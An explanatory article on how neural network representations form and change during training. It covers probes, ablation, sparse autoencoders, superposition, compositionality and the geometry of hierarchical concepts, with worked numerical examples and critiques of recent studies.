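# How representations in neural networks change during training

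## What a representation is and how training changes it

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Along the way, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers. A representation is a pattern among these numbers that carries information about the input, for example that a photograph shows an animal or that a sentence is in French. Representations form during training, an automatic procedure that uses examples to adjust the network, and they can keep changing until training stops.

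### Inside a network

The smallest working part of a neural network is the unit, or neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's input. A layer of 512 units therefore turns every input into a list of 512 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. Training adjusts the weights, which moves the points in this space.

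Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which keep a separate activation vector for each token and update it layer by layer. Components called attention heads carry information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a weight for every earlier token, then adds information from those tokens to the current token's vector in proportion to the weights. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, gives the example "She liked the marinated lamb", where some heads put a large weight on "marinated" at the position of "lamb". This helps distinguish the meat from the animal.

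Training needs a measure of the model's error, called the loss. For language models this is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. If the text runs "I like my coffee with cream and" and the next word is "sugar", a model that gave "sugar" a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and a model that gave it one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of 10.8. Published loss figures are averages over many tokens, so a smooth curve can hide abrupt gains on some kinds of text.

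Gradient descent brings the loss down. For every weight, the procedure works out how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient, ∇L. A gradient step then moves all the weights θ a short distance against it:

θ ← θ − η∇L

The learning rate, η, sets the length of the step. Each step uses a small batch of examples, and training a language model takes many thousands of steps.

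### Why learning about one input moves the others

A single layer is enough to show something that matters for every later question about development. Take a layer with no nonlinearity, h = Wx, where x is the input vector, W the table of weights and h the layer's activation vector (often called the hidden vector). Let δ stand for the gradient of the loss with respect to h, which points in the direction in which moving h would raise the loss fastest. The gradient with respect to W is then δxᵀ, a table whose entries multiply each component of δ by each component of x. One step on x changes the weights by

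ΔW = −η δ xᵀ

Now feed in some other input x′ that played no part in the step. Its hidden vector has moved too, by

Δh′ = ΔW x′ = −η δ (xᵀx′)

The last factor is the inner product of the two inputs, which is the sum of the products of their matching components. It measures how much the inputs overlap.

Some small numbers make this concrete. Let the input have three components, standing for "has fur", "barks" and "has wheels". A dog is (1, 1, 0), a cat (1, 0, 0) and a car (0, 0, 1). Let the first row of W be (1, 0, 0) and the second (0, 1, 1), so that the dog's hidden vector starts at (1, 1). Suppose the training target for the dog is (0.5, 2), with half the squared distance as the loss. Then δ = (1, 1) − (0.5, 2) = (0.5, −1), and with η = 0.1 a single step on the dog alone has these effects:

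| Input | Inner product with the dog | Hidden vector before | Hidden vector after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | (1, 1) | (0.9, 1.2) |
| Cat | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.95, 0.1) |
| Car | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The cat's hidden vector moved half as far as the dog's, in the same direction, though no cat appeared in training. The network has generalised if it should treat dogs and cats similarly. Otherwise, the step has made the cat's vector worse, and later steps on cats will have to correct it. If an input had a negative inner product with the dog input, its hidden vector would have moved in the opposite direction.

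The formula is exact for one linear layer under plain gradient descent and only a guide elsewhere. Most layers also add a constant to each unit (a bias), which training adjusts too. This adds 1 to every inner product, so even the car's representation would move a little. In a deep network, x is itself the output of earlier layers, so the relevant overlap is between the network's current representations, which training is changing at the same time. Large models also mostly use refinements of gradient descent, such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Inputs still share weights in all these cases, so their representations don't develop independently.

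### Present, readable and used

The phrase "the network represents X" can mean that information about X is present in the activations, that a simple method can read it out, or that the network uses it to produce its output. Each claim needs different evidence, and researchers have often conflated them.

The claim that a network's activations contain some piece of information is a very weak one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a standard transformer language model with smooth activation functions almost surely gives any two different prompts different activation vectors at the last token. The paper also reports no collisions in billions of comparisons on six existing models, and it presents an algorithm that rebuilds the exact prompt from the activations at a single layer. The theorem already holds for random weights, so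 anything the text itself determines, such as its language or whether its subject is singular or plural, is present before training. Training can't add this information, only change its form and how the rest of the network uses it.

To show that information is readable, researchers train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict some property of the input from the network's activations while the network stays fixed. The probe's accuracy depends heavily on how they define the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes distinguished white pieces from black ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 per cent. The two descriptions contain the same information if you know whose turn it is, but only the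 second is in the activations in a form that a linear probe can use. Lee and colleagues conclude that claims about what is readable have a definite meaning only if they specify the model, layer, feature and data.

A probe's accuracy can overstate or understate what a network represents. A powerful probe may learn the task with little help from the network, so Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed comparing its score with the same probe's score on a control task with arbitrary labels. A linear probe may also miss structure that a nonlinear one recovers. When a probe's accuracy rises during training, it is therefore safe to conclude that the property has become easier to decode with that type of probe, but not that the information was previously absent.

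Information can be present in a representation, and readable by a probe, without the network using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends testing for use by removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. Removing it is called ablation. Amnesic probing, a method from Elazar and colleagues (2021), finds the directions in activation space from which a probe can read a property, deletes them, and measures the effect on the model's behaviour. Deleting any directions may do some harm, so the method's control, described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), is to delete the same number of randomly chosen directions. Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe reads a property is not correlated with how much the property matters to the task.

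The information a probe can decode from a network's activations can differ from the information the network uses to produce its answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) showed this in a vision transformer that counted squares and rectangles without error. The network has one activation vector for each patch of the image, plus a summary vector from which it produces the answer. The experiment used patching, a relative of ablation that replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a different input. In the last layers, probes decoded the total count from the object patches with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet patching those vectors had no effect. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but moving one object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images,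 but the experiment covered only one network on a toy task, at a single point in its training.

Ablating part of a network can also have no effect simply because other parts do the same work. Trott and a colleague disabled the attention heads that linked ambiguous words to their cues, at many points in training, and compared the damage with that from disabling random heads. Early in training, the ablation had no effect, as expected of a model that can't yet tell the meanings apart. Later it weakened that ability but never eliminated it, and larger models, where several heads did overlapping work, kept more of it.

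### Features as directions

Whole activation vectors are hard to interpret, so researchers look for components, which they call features. They usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, given by a vector v whose inner product with the activation vector h measures how strongly the feature is present. Adding more of v to h should make the network behave as if the feature were more strongly present. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model write more about the bridge.

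Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this idea, that every feature is a direction, from a weak version, that some features are. The strong version looks false. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is hard to refute because a defender can say that any counterexample is not one of the features it covers. The idea therefore remains a working assumption that researchers have to test for each feature.

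If features are directions, one would like a list of them without having to guess in advance what to probe for. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. (The dictionary usually has far more entries than the layer has units, since networks seem to pack in more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition.) In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, it works as follows:

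z = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

The encoder W_enc computes a score for every dictionary entry. The top-k rule, which goes back to Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. If four entries have scores of 2.1, 0.3, 1.4 and −0.2, and k = 2, the rule keeps only the first and third. The decoder W_dec holds one vector per entry, called its decoder direction. In this example, the reconstruction ĥ is 2.1 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the third, plus the constant vector b. Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activation h and its reconstruction.

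A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having found the network's real parts. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with k = 1 could copy every activation perfectly and reveal no structure. Their actual dictionaries also lose a good deal of information. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-entry autoencoder, the language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

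Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that sparse autoencoders yield plausible-looking features even on networks with random weights, and that two autoencoders with different random initializations can learn different dictionaries. Researchers therefore need to compare a feature found late in training with the untrained network before attributing it to training. They also need to ablate the feature before claiming that the network uses it.

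### Checkpoints and the Pythia models

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved at one point in training. Researchers can run the same probe or ablation on a series of checkpoints to see how the result changes. Comparing dictionary features across checkpoints requires additional tools, such as crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that use one shared set of features for several checkpoints.

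Much of the evidence on language models comes from Pythia, a public series of 16 models from the non-profit research group EleutherAI (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Each size has two versions, one trained on a large English text collection and the other on the same collection with near-duplicates removed. The smallest models have 6 layers with 512-dimensional activations, and the largest have 36 layers with 5,120-dimensional activations. Within each version, all sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between them don't come from the data.

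EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card lists 154 checkpoints for every Pythia model: step 0, before training; steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512; and every thousandth step up to 143,000, when training ends. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and the whole run about 300 billion. Trott reports that Pythia models begin to separate the meanings of ambiguous words rather sharply around step 1,000. The nearest public checkpoints are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so a change that took 50 steps could look the same as one that took 400.

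### What a finished network leaves out

Studying only the finished network can miss how its representations formed. In the linear layer above, the final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of the contributions from each training step, and many different sequences of steps add up to the same total. Someone who had only the final W could not tell whether the cat's hidden vector ended up where it did because of training on cats or on dogs. A feature that formed early and later disappeared may also leave no trace in the final weights.

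Early training can leave traces in a finished network that are mistaken for functional parts. Image classifiers contain units that respond to only one class of object, and studying these units once seemed a promising way to understand the network. Later studies, which Biderman, Khan and colleagues summarise, found that this selectivity hurts performance and is left over from early training.

Stecher's *From birth to loss of representations in artificial neural networks* describes representational change along three dimensions. Composition concerns the parts of a representation, hierarchy concerns how representations rank from general to specific, and time concerns how the parts and the ranking change during training. Many studies report that these changes happen in a particular order, such as broad distinctions before fine ones or simple features before complex ones. It is difficult to tell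 which of these orders are properties of the networks and which come from the probes, dictionaries and checkpoint spacings researchers use to observe them.

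## What representations are composed of

Stecher gives the example of a network that recognises dogs, whose representation DOG has the constituents HEAD, BODY and TAIL. These match parts of the animal, but a representation of something with parts doesn't have to have parts itself. A single letter, for example, can stand for a whole sentence. Elsewhere Stecher lists FUR and BARKS among the constituents of DOG, and barking isn't part of a dog in the way that its tail is. So the parts of a representation need a definition of their own.

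*Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (van Gelder, 1989) gives a general definition, in which a representation has compositional structure if a systematic procedure builds it from parts in a fixed set. In symbols, r = F(c₁, …, cₙ), where the constituents c₁, …, cₙ come from that set and the rule F is the same for every representation. The definition doesn't specify what the constituents are or how F combines them, and there are at least four ways to specify these.

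### Four kinds of constituent

Neurons are the simplest candidates for the parts of a representation. Stecher takes DOG to consist of the neural elements that are active when the network predicts "dog", and HEAD, BODY and TAIL to be distinguishable subsets of those elements. The rule F pools the subsets. This works only if the neurons that represent heads differ from those that represent tails.

Constituents can also be directions in activation space that add together, so that DOG is the vector head + body + tail. Sparse autoencoders assume something similar. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) write this assumption more generally as x = Σ Sᵢfᵢ. Each feature i has its own subspace, which Sᵢ describes, and fᵢ gives a position in it. For an ordinary feature, the subspace is a line and fᵢ is a strength, while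 a circular feature, such as the days of the week, needs a plane. Nearly all the fᵢ are zero on any one input.

A third reading looks at wiring. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described, in *Zoom In*, a car detector in an image classifier that takes its input from window, car-body and wheel detectors in an earlier layer. These are parts in the sense that the network computes the car feature from them. They need not be parts of the result. Suppose the car unit adds up half the activation of each of the three detectors. Windows and wheels at full strength then give it an activation of 1, and so do windows and a car body. Nothing in the number 1 distinguishes the two cases. (In a transformer, where each layer adds its output to the existing vector, the window feature can survive next to the car feature, and is then a constituent in both senses.)

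Pooling and adding both discard arrangement. If the features carry no information about position, head + body + tail is the same vector for a dog and for a jumble with the tail where the head should be. The car detector encodes arrangement in its weights, which make it respond more strongly to windows above wheels. The remaining option is to encode arrangement in the activations by binding each constituent to a role, such as head to "front" and tail to "rear".

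### Storing who bit whom

The difference is easier to see in sentences, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same words. Let dog be the vector (1, 2) and man be (3, 1). We can leave out "bites" because it contributes the same thing to both sentences.

| Method | "Dog bites man" | "Man bites dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Concatenation | (1, 2, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 1, 2) |
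| Gödel number | 1944 | 864 |
| Tensor product | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

Adding the representations of a sentence's words loses their order, and so does pooling the neurons active for each word. A wired-in detector could respond to only one of two sentences that contain the same words in different orders, but a network relying on such detectors would need a separate one for every sentence.

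Concatenation gives each role its own slot, so the whole contains an unchanged copy of each constituent. Van Gelder calls such schemes concatenative. He contrasts them with schemes that are only functionally compositional, where reliable procedures build the whole from its parts and recover the parts again, but the whole contains no copies of them. His example is Gödel numbering, which raises successive prime numbers to the codes of successive symbols. If dog has code 3 and man has code 5, "dog bites man" becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Factorising 1944 gives back 3 and 5 in the right order, though neither digit appears in it. In van Gelder's phrase, "representations of structure need not be structured representations". The car unit alone doesn't meet even this looser standard, since no procedure recovers the windows and wheels from its activation.

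The tensor product, which Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed as a way for neural networks to hold symbolic structures, binds a filler to a role by multiplying every component of one vector by every component of the other. The representation of the whole is the sum of the bindings:

r = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

If the role vectors are agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, −1), then dog ⊗ agent is (1, 1, 2, 2), man ⊗ patient is (3, −3, 1, −1), and their sum is (4, −2, 3, 1). To find out who did the biting, we split the sum into the pairs (4, −2) and (3, 1), take the inner product of each pair with the agent vector, and divide by 2, the agent vector's squared length. This gives (1, 2), the vector for dog. Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so including the verb as a third role would require role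 vectors with a third dimension.

If the role vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the tensor product puts the agent in two units and the patient in the other two. This is concatenation, although Van Gelder counts tensor products as functional rather than concatenative. The two versions differ only in the choice of axes, so a linear layer can convert one into the other. Whether a sentence's parts sit in separate neurons is therefore a weak guide to what later layers can do with them.

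Tensor products have limits too. A network that adds the representations of "dog bites man" and "cat bites mouse" gets the same total as it would for "dog bites mouse" and "cat bites man", whatever vectors it uses. The theorist also has to choose the roles. Smolensky describes one scheme that binds each symbol to its position in a string and another that binds it to its two neighbours. The second can't distinguish a string of three a's from a string of four.

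### More features than neurons

If each neuron stood for one feature, a layer could hold no more features than it has neurons. Superposition gets round this limit by giving features directions that are not at right angles. The smallest interesting case has three features in a layer of two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The cosine between each pair of feature directions is −0.5. A feature's readout is the inner product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, or zero if that product is negative.

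| Active features | Activation vector | Readout for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| b | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly, because the interference it causes is negative and the readout discards it. Two features active together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues found that small networks trained to compress sparse features settle into arrangements like this one.

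Individual neurons are poor units for describing this layer. The second neuron has an activation of 0.87 both when b is active alone and when a and b are active together, so its value doesn't show whether a is present. Ablating it turns both b and c into (−0.5, 0), which makes them indistinguishable. The feature directions still describe the layer correctly, but finding them requires a method that doesn't assume one feature per neuron, such as a sparse autoencoder.

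### Whether there is one correct decomposition

An entry in a small dictionary is often replaced by several narrower entries in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. An entry for dogs might become separate entries for terriers, puppies and dogs in stories. If a layer had one true list of features, dictionaries of different sizes should largely agree, with the larger ones adding rarer features. The narrower entries could be finer features that were there all along, or arbitrary slices of something continuous.

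Michaud and colleagues show how slicing can happen. They trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on points from a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 entries, each entry covered its own arc, and the arcs got shorter as entries were added. The loss kept falling for dozens of entries, even though a circle has no natural number of pieces. In a simulation where one common feature behaved like this and all the others were simple, a dictionary with 100 million entries captured only 3 million features. The effect depends on geometry, because extra entries soon stopped reducing the loss when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. They leave open which case is closer to real networks.

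Absorption is another distortion, in which narrower entries include part of what a general entry should represent. Suppose a network represents every dog as the sum of an animal direction and a dog direction. A dictionary with one entry for each direction needs two active entries per dog. If the dog entry points along the sum instead, only one is needed, and training favors this because sparse autoencoders are trained to use few entries. The animal entry then fires on cats and horses but not on dogs, so someone reading the dictionary would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent dogs as animals.

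The features in a dictionary also depend on the random starting weights, which are set by a number called the seed (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). To study which features change with the seed, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on the same activations from one layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

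The unstable features mattered less. Removing them did little harm to reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when four were removed for every stable one to make up for their rarity. They were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 39 per cent of unstable features and 11 per cent of stable ones. Longer training didn't eliminate them, and about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

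Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many of these features are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe the data in that plane about equally well. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features in one dictionary spanned a subspace close to the one spanned by the unstable features in the others.

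This is a good reply to the objection that unstable features are just noise, but it doesn't validate the individual features. The shared region is also large, with an effective dimension roughly 60 per cent of the layer's, compared with 80 per cent for the stable features. Even two random subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal. In the artificial data, crowding is enough to cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

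Some of the disagreement between sparse autoencoders comes from too little training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. They matched features once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For one common type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the shared fraction was 2 per cent at 5 million activations, 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well long before its features stabilise.

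Looser matching would have hidden the problem, because at 5 million activations both pairings already gave 67 per cent of features the same partner, but the partners could be very different from each other. With another type of autoencoder, a feature for medical words was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. More data didn't reliably reduce absorption either.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that autoencoders trained on a fraction of the data learn the same features as those trained on all of it, provided that the amount of data grows without limit, training finds the best solution, and that solution is unique. Whether the solution is unique is disputed, and data like the crowded plane may not have a unique one. The evidence so far supports treating a dictionary as one usable description of a layer, but not treating its entries as the layer's basic units. Features that recur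 across seeds deserve more trust than the rest. A feature that seems to appear between two checkpoints may only be a new choice of directions in a subspace that was already there.

### Parts and new combinations

People usually care about composition because it seems to explain abilities such as understanding new sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states the traditional principle that the structure of an expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that only classical symbolic representations could explain such abilities, and van Gelder replied that functional composition could too, at least in principle.

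But having parts does not guarantee that a network can handle new combinations of them. Suppose a network represents sentences by concatenation, with one input unit for each word in each slot, and its training data includes "dog bites man" but no sentence with a dog as the patient. The input for "dog as patient" is then zero in every example. The gradient step from the previous section, −ηδxᵀ, is zero wherever x is zero, so the weights from that input keep their random initial values. When the network is given "man bites dog", its representation has a separate unit for each part, but the weights from one of those units are untrained. If dog and cat had overlapping vectors, or if the slots shared weights, training on other sentences would have helped.

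Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argued that the networks of the time could not show strong systematicity as researchers were using them, and that the choice between concatenative and functional composition was not the critical issue. To establish that a network generalises to new combinations, researchers have to test it on combinations withheld from training.

### Compositional data and the dimension of representations

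In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) asked whether text whose parts combine more freely produces more complicated representations. They generated 17-word sentences by filling 12 positions with words from lists of 50. In the freest dataset, each of the 12 words was chosen independently. In the others, neighbouring words were chosen together in fixed groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three independent choices without changing how often each word occurred. They also made a version of each dataset with the words in every sentence shuffled.

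The study fed these sentences to Pythia and other language models and measured the dimension of the last token's activation vectors in two ways. Linear dimension is the number of directions needed to capture 99 per cent of the variance. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a possibly curved surface, such as two for a point on a globe. To estimate intrinsic dimension, the study divided each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. If the points are spread evenly in D dimensions, the fraction of these ratios below μ is 1 − μ^(−D), so the median ratio is 2 along a line and about 1.07 in ten dimensions.

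In trained models, both dimensions were higher for datasets with more free choices. Intrinsic dimension was in the tens regardless of model size, while linear dimension was around a thousand and grew in proportion to layer width. Shuffling the words lowered the intrinsic dimension and raised the linear one. Unlike intrinsic dimension, linear dimension also closely followed how well a file-compression program could shrink the text, except in two of the smaller models. The study concludes that linear dimension reflects the variety of word sequences, and intrinsic dimension the variety of meanings.

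Changes over training complicate this conclusion. Datasets with more free choices already had higher intrinsic dimension at the start of training, before the models had learned anything about meaning. That ordering persisted throughout training for ordinary sentences, but for shuffled text the differences between datasets had largely vanished by about step 1,000. Scores on language benchmarks began to climb at around the same time. This fits the idea that the models had begun to extract meaning, which shuffled text lacks, but the evidence is only that the two changes roughly coincided, and the public checkpoints are hundreds of steps apart.

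Intrinsic dimension also doesn't count constituents. After training, the least and most constrained datasets differed by about 25 dimensions but only nine free choices. A single choice among 50 words can vary along several dimensions, so a change in the total doesn't show which parts a representation has gained or lost.

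## What makes one representation more general than another

Researchers use "general" in at least five senses, so the claim that networks learn general features before specific ones depends on which sense is meant. One representation may be called more general than another because it has fewer constituents, fires on more inputs, stands for a higher category, stays the same under more changes to the input, or helps with more tasks. In the table, C(A) is the set of constituents of a representation A, T(A) is the set of tokens or images on which A is active (its firing set), and G(A) is the set of changes to the input that leave A the same.

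| Sense | A is more general than B if | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Constituents | C(A) ⊊ C(B) | List the parts of each and compare the lists |
| Firing set | T(B) ⊊ T(A) | Run both on the same inputs and count the overlap |
| Category tree | A's concept is an ancestor of B's | Look up both concepts in an independent taxonomy |
| Invariance | G(B) ⊊ G(A) | Alter inputs and measure how far each representation moves |
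| Usefulness | A supports other tasks better than B | Freeze each, train a new readout on other tasks, compare scores |

The symbol ⊊ means "is a proper subset of". The set formulas leave many pairs, such as DOG and BLUE, unranked because neither set is a subset of the other.

### Constituents and firing sets

Stecher counts one representation as more general than another if its constituents are a subset of the other's. CAT consists of MEOWS, WARM-BLOODED and NURSING, while MAMMAL has only WARM-BLOODED and NURSING. Similarly, VERTEBRATE includes the backbone that DOG and CAT share, but not the barking or meowing. Stecher also treats having fewer constituents, or fewer active neural elements, as a sign of abstractness within one hierarchy. Counting is less reliable than the subset rule, because it would rank BLUE, which has one constituent, above MAMMAL, and because with superposition a single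 feature can involve every neuron in the layer.

Whether fewer constituents also means a larger firing set depends on how the network combines them. If CAT fires only when all its constituents are present, then MAMMAL, which has fewer conditions to meet, fires on everything that CAT does and more. But a unit can also fire when any one of its inputs is active, in which case adding a constituent makes the firing set larger. For example, a vehicle unit that takes input from car and truck detectors starts firing on boats too when training connects it to a boat detector.

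Exact inclusion of firing sets is rare in practice, since one stray token breaks it, so researchers measure the fraction of one set that lies inside the other. Suppose feature u fires on 1,000 tokens, feature v fires on 100, and they share 90:

|T(u) ∩ T(v)| / |T(v)| = 90 / 100 = 0.9

|T(u) ∩ T(v)| / |T(u)| = 90 / 1,000 = 0.09

A test of whether u contains v has to divide the overlap between their sets by the size of v's set. The result shows that u covers nearly all of v, whereas dividing by the size of u's set shows only that v accounts for a small part of u.

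It is easy to confuse which feature's set to divide by. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) define a Containment Index of u with respect to v that divides by u's set. Such a ratio can't exceed 1, yet they report values from 5 to 80, and 243 for one feature. They also call a feature a root of the hierarchy if its index is at least 10. These values only make sense as counts of the features that a feature contains. When they draw the hierarchy's links, however, they correctly divide by the narrower feature's set.

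The overlap must also be larger than chance would produce. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, u fires on 5 per cent, so it would cover about 5 of v's 100 tokens by chance. It covers 90, which is 18 times as many. This ratio is called the lift. A feature that fires on 95 per cent of all tokens would cover about 95 of v's tokens even if the two were unrelated, so its lift would be 1. Stecher and colleagues require a lift above 2, but their printed formula divides by v's firing rate as well as u's. Under that formula, two unrelated features score 1 divided by v's firing rate, which is 200 here, so the filter would let through almost any narrow feature. Their separate threshold, set so that they expect at most ten accidental links, gives better protection.

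### Broad features without broad meanings

A feature can fire on many tokens without representing an abstract concept. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues found about 37 features that fired on every token late in training. By the set formula, each of them contains every other feature, but their activity gives later layers no information about the input. Another of their long-lived features responded most strongly to the symbol that software prints in place of a character it can't decode.

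One feature's firing set can also contain another's because of where words occur, even when the words' meanings are unrelated. One feature in the same model responds to words that open sentences, such as "Although" and "However". The features it contains include one for hashtags and one for fragments separated by slashes, neither of which is a kind of sentence opener. Stecher and colleagues classify 99.6 per cent of the 916 links in the main part of their hierarchy as not taxonomic because the two linked features share fewer than half of their eight strongest tokens. That test is too strict, so the individual examples are better evidence than the percentage. For instance, an animal feature that responds most strongly to "animal", "species" and "wildlife" would fail the test when paired with a dog feature, even though dogs are animals.

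Absorption causes the opposite error. If a dictionary's "animal" entry doesn't fire on dogs, the "dog" and "animal" entries never fire on the same input, even if the network represents every dog as an animal.

### Category trees as geometry

An independent taxonomy avoids some of these problems. The usual choice is WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories and subcategories. Because WordNet ranks concepts, researchers still have to show that the network's representations follow the same ranking. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a geometric way to do this for the final layer of a language model.

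The final layer compares a context vector, λ(x), with a fixed unembedding vector, γ(y), for each token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). Park and colleagues identify a concept w with the set Y(w) of tokens that have that attribute, so Y(mammal) includes "dog" and "cat". A concept z is subordinate to w if Y(z) ⊆ Y(w). This definition compares lists of words supplied by the researcher, not the firing sets of features.

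They then ask what an "animal" vector ought to do. Adding it to the context vector should make animal words more probable without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat", or of mammals against birds. Adding a vector ℓ changes the logarithm of the odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by

ℓᵀ(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

In this idealised case, all animal words must have the same inner product with the animal vector, so "cat" counts as an animal exactly as much as "dog" does. A high place in the category tree therefore brings a kind of invariance, because the animal readout doesn't depend on which animal the word names.

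A right angle follows. The difference between the mammal vector and the animal vector separates mammals from other animals. This is a contrast among animals, which the animal vector must leave alone, so the two are perpendicular:

ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)

For example, let animal be the vector (2, 0), mammal (2, 1) and bird (2, −1). Subtracting animal from mammal leaves (0, 1), which is perpendicular to animal. Mammal and bird share the animal component and have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Each is the animal vector plus a refinement, so if composition is read as addition, animal also has fewer constituents than mammal or bird.

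Angles depend on the coordinates, so Park and colleagues first centre and rescale the unembedding vectors to make them vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. The right angles are no longer present without the rescaling.

They tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and projected the other 30 per cent onto it. The theory predicts that members of a category should score 1 and other words 0. For most categories, the held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. The cosine between a parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to 0, as predicted. LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results.

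Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding a plant-to-animal vector. On average, it raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 and changed those of reptiles against mammals by only −0.06. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, so individual pairs often moved noticeably. The calculation also uses only inner products of the model's fixed vectors, so it is another check on the geometry and does not show that the model computes with these categories.

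### Whether the right angles mean anything

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a LessWrong post, objects that whitening in a high-dimensional space makes almost everything perpendicular. In its example, six tokens, a to f, have whitened vectors that are exactly perpendicular. Tokens a, b and c form a nonsense category, "blegg", and a alone forms another, "lant". If the blegg vector is the average (a + b + c)/3, its inner product with a is 1/3, and so is its inner product with itself. The blegg vector is therefore perpendicular to lant minus blegg, even though the categories are meaningless. (The post uses the sum a + b + c, for which this relation fails, but the argument works with the average.) The post also reproduced the published plots with made-up categories, and with random, untrained unembedding vectors.

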